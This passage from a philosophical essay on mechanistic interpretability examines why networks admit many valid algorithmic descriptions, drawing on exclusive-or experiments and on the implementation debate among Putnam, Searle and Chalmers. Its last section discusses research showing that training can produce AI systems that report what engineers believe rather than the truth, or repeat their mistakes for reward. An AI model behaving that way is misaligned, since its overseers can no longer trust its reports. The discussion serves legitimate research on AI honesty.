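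| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both algorithms correctly predict the output after every swap. For example, if we start with the input (1, 0) and copy the value of "both" from (1, 1), keeping *h*₁ and "at least one" as they were, the units become (1, 1, 1) and the output is 0, as the not-both algorithm predicts. If we start with (1, 0) again and copy "only *y*" from (0, 1), the units become (1, 1, 0), a combination that no input produces. The output is 2, which counts as 1, as the only-one algorithm predicts.

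*h*₃ carries the information that both inputs are 1, and the algorithms seem to conflict on whether the network uses it. If a researcher raises *h*₃ while holding "at least one" fixed, the output can change from 1 to 0. If she raises it while holding "only *x*" and "only *y*" fixed, *h*₁ and *h*₂ have to rise too, and the output stays the same. Both results are facts about the network and are consistent with each other, but neither shows which quantities she should hold fixed.

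The same problem affects sides and angles. Suppose a network stores one number for a figure's sides and another for its angles, and answers questions about each from the matching number. If a researcher changes the first number and holds the second fixed, the answers about angles stay the same, and the two concepts look separate. But the difference between the numbers also shows whether the figure is closed, because a closed figure has as many angles as sides and an open chain has one fewer angle than sides. If the researcher instead changes the number of sides and holds this difference fixed, the answers about angles change too, and the network seems to work out the angles from the sides.

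### Counting the descriptions that pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts in trained networks. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or, then tried two common strategies for explaining the network.

One strategy finds a circuit, a part of the network that can do the task by itself, and then interprets its units as logic gates. Méloux and colleagues enumerated the circuits and found 85 with perfect accuracy. On average, each had about 536 interpretations consistent with its units' activations, for a total of 45,543. The other strategy starts with an algorithm and searches the network for it. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 placements with a perfect score on swaps, including some for each algorithm.

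Larger networks had more descriptions. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers alone.

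These totals overstate the problem for content. They count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, although the network might have a spare copy. A circuit can also do the task alone even if the intact network doesn't rely on it. The perfect scores for two different algorithms are more troubling, because swaps are supposed to show how the intact network works.

An interpreter also has more freedom in describing a network with one simple task than a network whose states serve many purposes. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of descriptions fell as they added gates, up to four. Beyond four, the changes were not statistically significant. The trend gives some reason to expect less ambiguity in language models, but nobody can enumerate a language model's circuits to check.

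### Maps that do the algorithm's work

The exclusive-or example used very simple maps, which only add and subtract activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function of a layer's activations. They proved that every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that does the task, under five assumptions:

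- One could list the possible inputs, as one could list all finite texts.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has enough units, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network does the task correctly.

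The second and third assumptions explain the result. Since a layer's activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can recover the input, calculate the value the algorithm's variable would have, and put that value in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the inverse of the map gives activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires. The map itself performs the algorithm's computation, so the network only has to preserve the identity of its input and be able to produce each output.

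The theorem covers only algorithms that give the same outputs as the network, but Sutter and colleagues also tested models that had not yet learned their task. In one experiment, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it has to name Juana as the recipient. The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. With a flexible map, they aligned this algorithm perfectly with models whose weights were still random. One model learned the task only after about 3,000 training steps, yet the most flexible map scored nearly 100% throughout the model's training. The scores of linear maps stayed much closer to the model's own performance.

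A second experiment used a small network that computes whether two pairs of items are both matched or both unmatched. Linear maps aligned well with an algorithm that checks each pair first, but much less well in the third layer, which suggests that the separate checks are no longer available there. With flexible maps the decline disappeared, so the apparent finding about where the network performs a step depended on the kind of map. However, an algorithm that begins by copying the first item scored only about 50% with every map, even the flexible ones. Sutter and colleagues think this is probably because their maps were not flexible enough. Their theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training can find it.

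### Walls that run programs

Philosophers had raised a more extreme version of this problem. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states. Searle wrote in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* that the wall behind him was running a word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. One can find such a pattern by listing the wall's successive states and pairing each with the next state of the program. If this pairing is enough for running a program, saying that a brain or a network runs one is uninformative.

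Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that the pairing covers only what actually happens. To run the program, the wall would also have to go into the right state if its input or its previous state had been different. He conceded that this requirement still allows too many implementations. A system that has the right outputs for its inputs, keeps a record of every input, and has a dial that stays wherever someone sets it will implement every automaton with those inputs and outputs, if the automaton's states have no parts. Chalmers therefore added that if a program's state has several components, each must correspond to a distinct part of the system.

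The networks in Sutter and colleagues' theorem keep a similar record of their input, because no layer loses information about it. They also behave as the algorithm says under swaps, so requiring the right counterfactual behavior does not exclude the unwanted algorithms. Chalmers's requirement about parts would exclude many of them if the parts had to be separate units. In the exclusive-or network, it would also exclude the two algorithms considered so far, leaving a third whose variables are *x*, *y* and "both". But researchers have good evidence that networks often spread one piece of information over many units, so they use coordinates that combine units to capture it. Without some limit on these combinations, the map can again perform the algorithm's computation itself.

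### Choosing among the descriptions

Barez and colleagues list "Interpretation vs. Truth" among the open problems of interpretability research. A proposal for choosing one description might rest on a fact about the network that makes that description correct, or on a convention that researchers find useful.

There are principled reasons to allow only linear maps. A linear map can't look up each input and calculate what the algorithm would do, and it picks out information that the next layer can use directly, as with "mine" and "theirs" in Othello. But networks don't seem to encode everything this way. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Requiring linearity also doesn't make the description unique, since the maps for both exclusive-or algorithms are linear. Requiring perpendicular directions, as Sutter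 and colleagues did, doesn't make it unique either. All the swaps still work when "only *x*" uses the direction (1.37, −0.37, −1) and "only *y*" uses (−0.37, 1.37, −1), with the numbers rounded, and when the not-both algorithm uses (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

One could instead prefer the simplest description. Each of the two algorithms has two inner variables and one final step, so simplicity doesn't decide between them. Simplicity didn't single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments either, and they doubt that an extra unit is a good reason to dismiss a rival explanation. Simplicity also depends on which variables one takes as basic. Preferring the simplest description is a convention unless some variables are objectively more natural than others, as Lewis thought some properties were. In that case, the simplest description might be correct for that reason.

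A better test is whether the map works on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible map on sentences with names it had not been trained on, it scored poorly. That result is good evidence that the map had learned something about particular names instead of how the model works, and no convention could have changed it. But flexible maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, so the test's outcome depends on how new the inputs are, which is partly up to the researcher.

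This test also affects what counts as evidence for a concept of sides. By the theorem's third assumption, for almost any answer to a single question, some change to the activations will produce it. So finding a change that alters one answer about sides and leaves one about angles the same is weak evidence. Finding one change that does this for figures and wordings that weren't used to choose it is much harder, and so is stronger evidence. But new inputs can't distinguish descriptions that agree about every input and every swap. The exclusive-or network, for example, has only four inputs, and both algorithms are right about all of them.

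Another response is to treat some descriptions as equivalent. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one implements the other. They test whether two models share an interpretation without first working out what it is:

1. They make a variant of one model by changing components that play no part in the task.
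2. They check whether the variant's activations are more similar to the original's than the other model's activations are, allowing for linear transformations.
3. They repeat this many times, starting from each model in turn.

If the variant is closer in a proportion *f* of the comparisons, the score is 1 − |2*f* − 1|. It is 1 when the variant is closer half the time, which means similarity doesn't distinguish the models, and 0 when the variant is always closer. Sun and Toneva calculated this score for networks built to check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. Four of their designs sorted the list and two counted its items. Networks with the same design scored high. Different sorting designs averaged 0.43 with each other, but sorting and counting designs averaged only 0.01. On the task of naming who received something, GPT-2 models averaged 0.13 with Pythia models,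 compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families.

This is evidence of real differences between networks. However, the method relies on a linear measure of similarity and on knowing which components matter for a task, and Méloux and colleagues found that the question of which components matter can have several answers. Sun and Toneva also define interpretations relative to a chosen level of abstraction, because they found that defining equivalence without one has absurd consequences.

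Their principle doesn't make the two exclusive-or algorithms equivalent. A network with two hidden units, one for the sum of the inputs and one for "both", can implement the not-both algorithm. But it can't implement the only-one algorithm, because its hidden units respond the same way to (1, 0) and (0, 1). The three-unit network therefore has two interpretations that aren't equivalent even by their principle.

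Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, think there is a single explanation to find. They hold that a network's computations implicitly contain an explanation of its behaviour, and that a faithful account must match the network's activations at each layer as well as its outputs. Neither exclusive-or algorithm meets this standard. "At least one" and "both" don't determine which input was 1, and "only *x*" and "only *y*" don't distinguish (0, 0) from (1, 1). But if we add *x* to the first pair, or "both" to the second, we can calculate all three units' activations exactly, so either pair becomes a complete description with one more variable.

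Any complete description of the network must therefore match its activations, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi rightly insist. But descriptions that match the activations can still use different variables, and a theory on which the variables correspond to the constituents of a belief requires one choice of variables to be correct.

### Beliefs that training can't draw out

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (June 2026), Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved a result that might seem to show that an AI system's beliefs are indeterminate too. Developers would like a system to report honestly what it believes about things they can't check. Friedl and colleagues represent both the world and the system's beliefs as causal models, which specify how variables influence one another and how probable their values are. They count an answer as honest if it gives the value that is most probable according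 to the system's own model.

Suppose engineers train a system to judge whether computer code is correct by rewarding it for agreeing with them. They make no mistakes during training, but the system will later see code with faults too subtle for them to notice. A system that tries to say what is true and a system that tries to say what the engineers think will get the same reward in training. If the training method doesn't favor either system, it may produce either one. Friedl and colleagues also prove that if the engineers make mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every system that gets the highest possible reward will be dishonest, because repeating the mistakes gets more reward.

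The main theorem therefore means that developers have no guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that dishonesty is likely. It also doesn't rule out methods that look inside the system, and Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability as a possible source of feedback.

The problem is missing evidence, because the developers can't tell from training which of the two systems they have. The systems would answer differently about the subtle faults, and each has a definite belief about the code. The proof assumes that these beliefs are definite. Friedl and colleagues take for granted that the system has a causal model with the same variables as the true one, and that each question names one of these variables. They set aside systems that divide up the world differently, and ask what it would mean for such a system to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in its own model.

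They also use a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. Under certain conditions, a system that keeps making nearly the best decisions however its environment shifts must have a nearly accurate causal model of that environment. The theorem lets one infer beliefs from outward dispositions, but it too starts from a given list of variables. That list determines whether the model has separate entries for a figure's sides and its angles or one entry for both. The choice doesn't affect honesty, as Friedl and colleagues define it, in this case, because with either list a system that thinks the figure is a triangle answers "three" when asked how many sides or how many angles it has.
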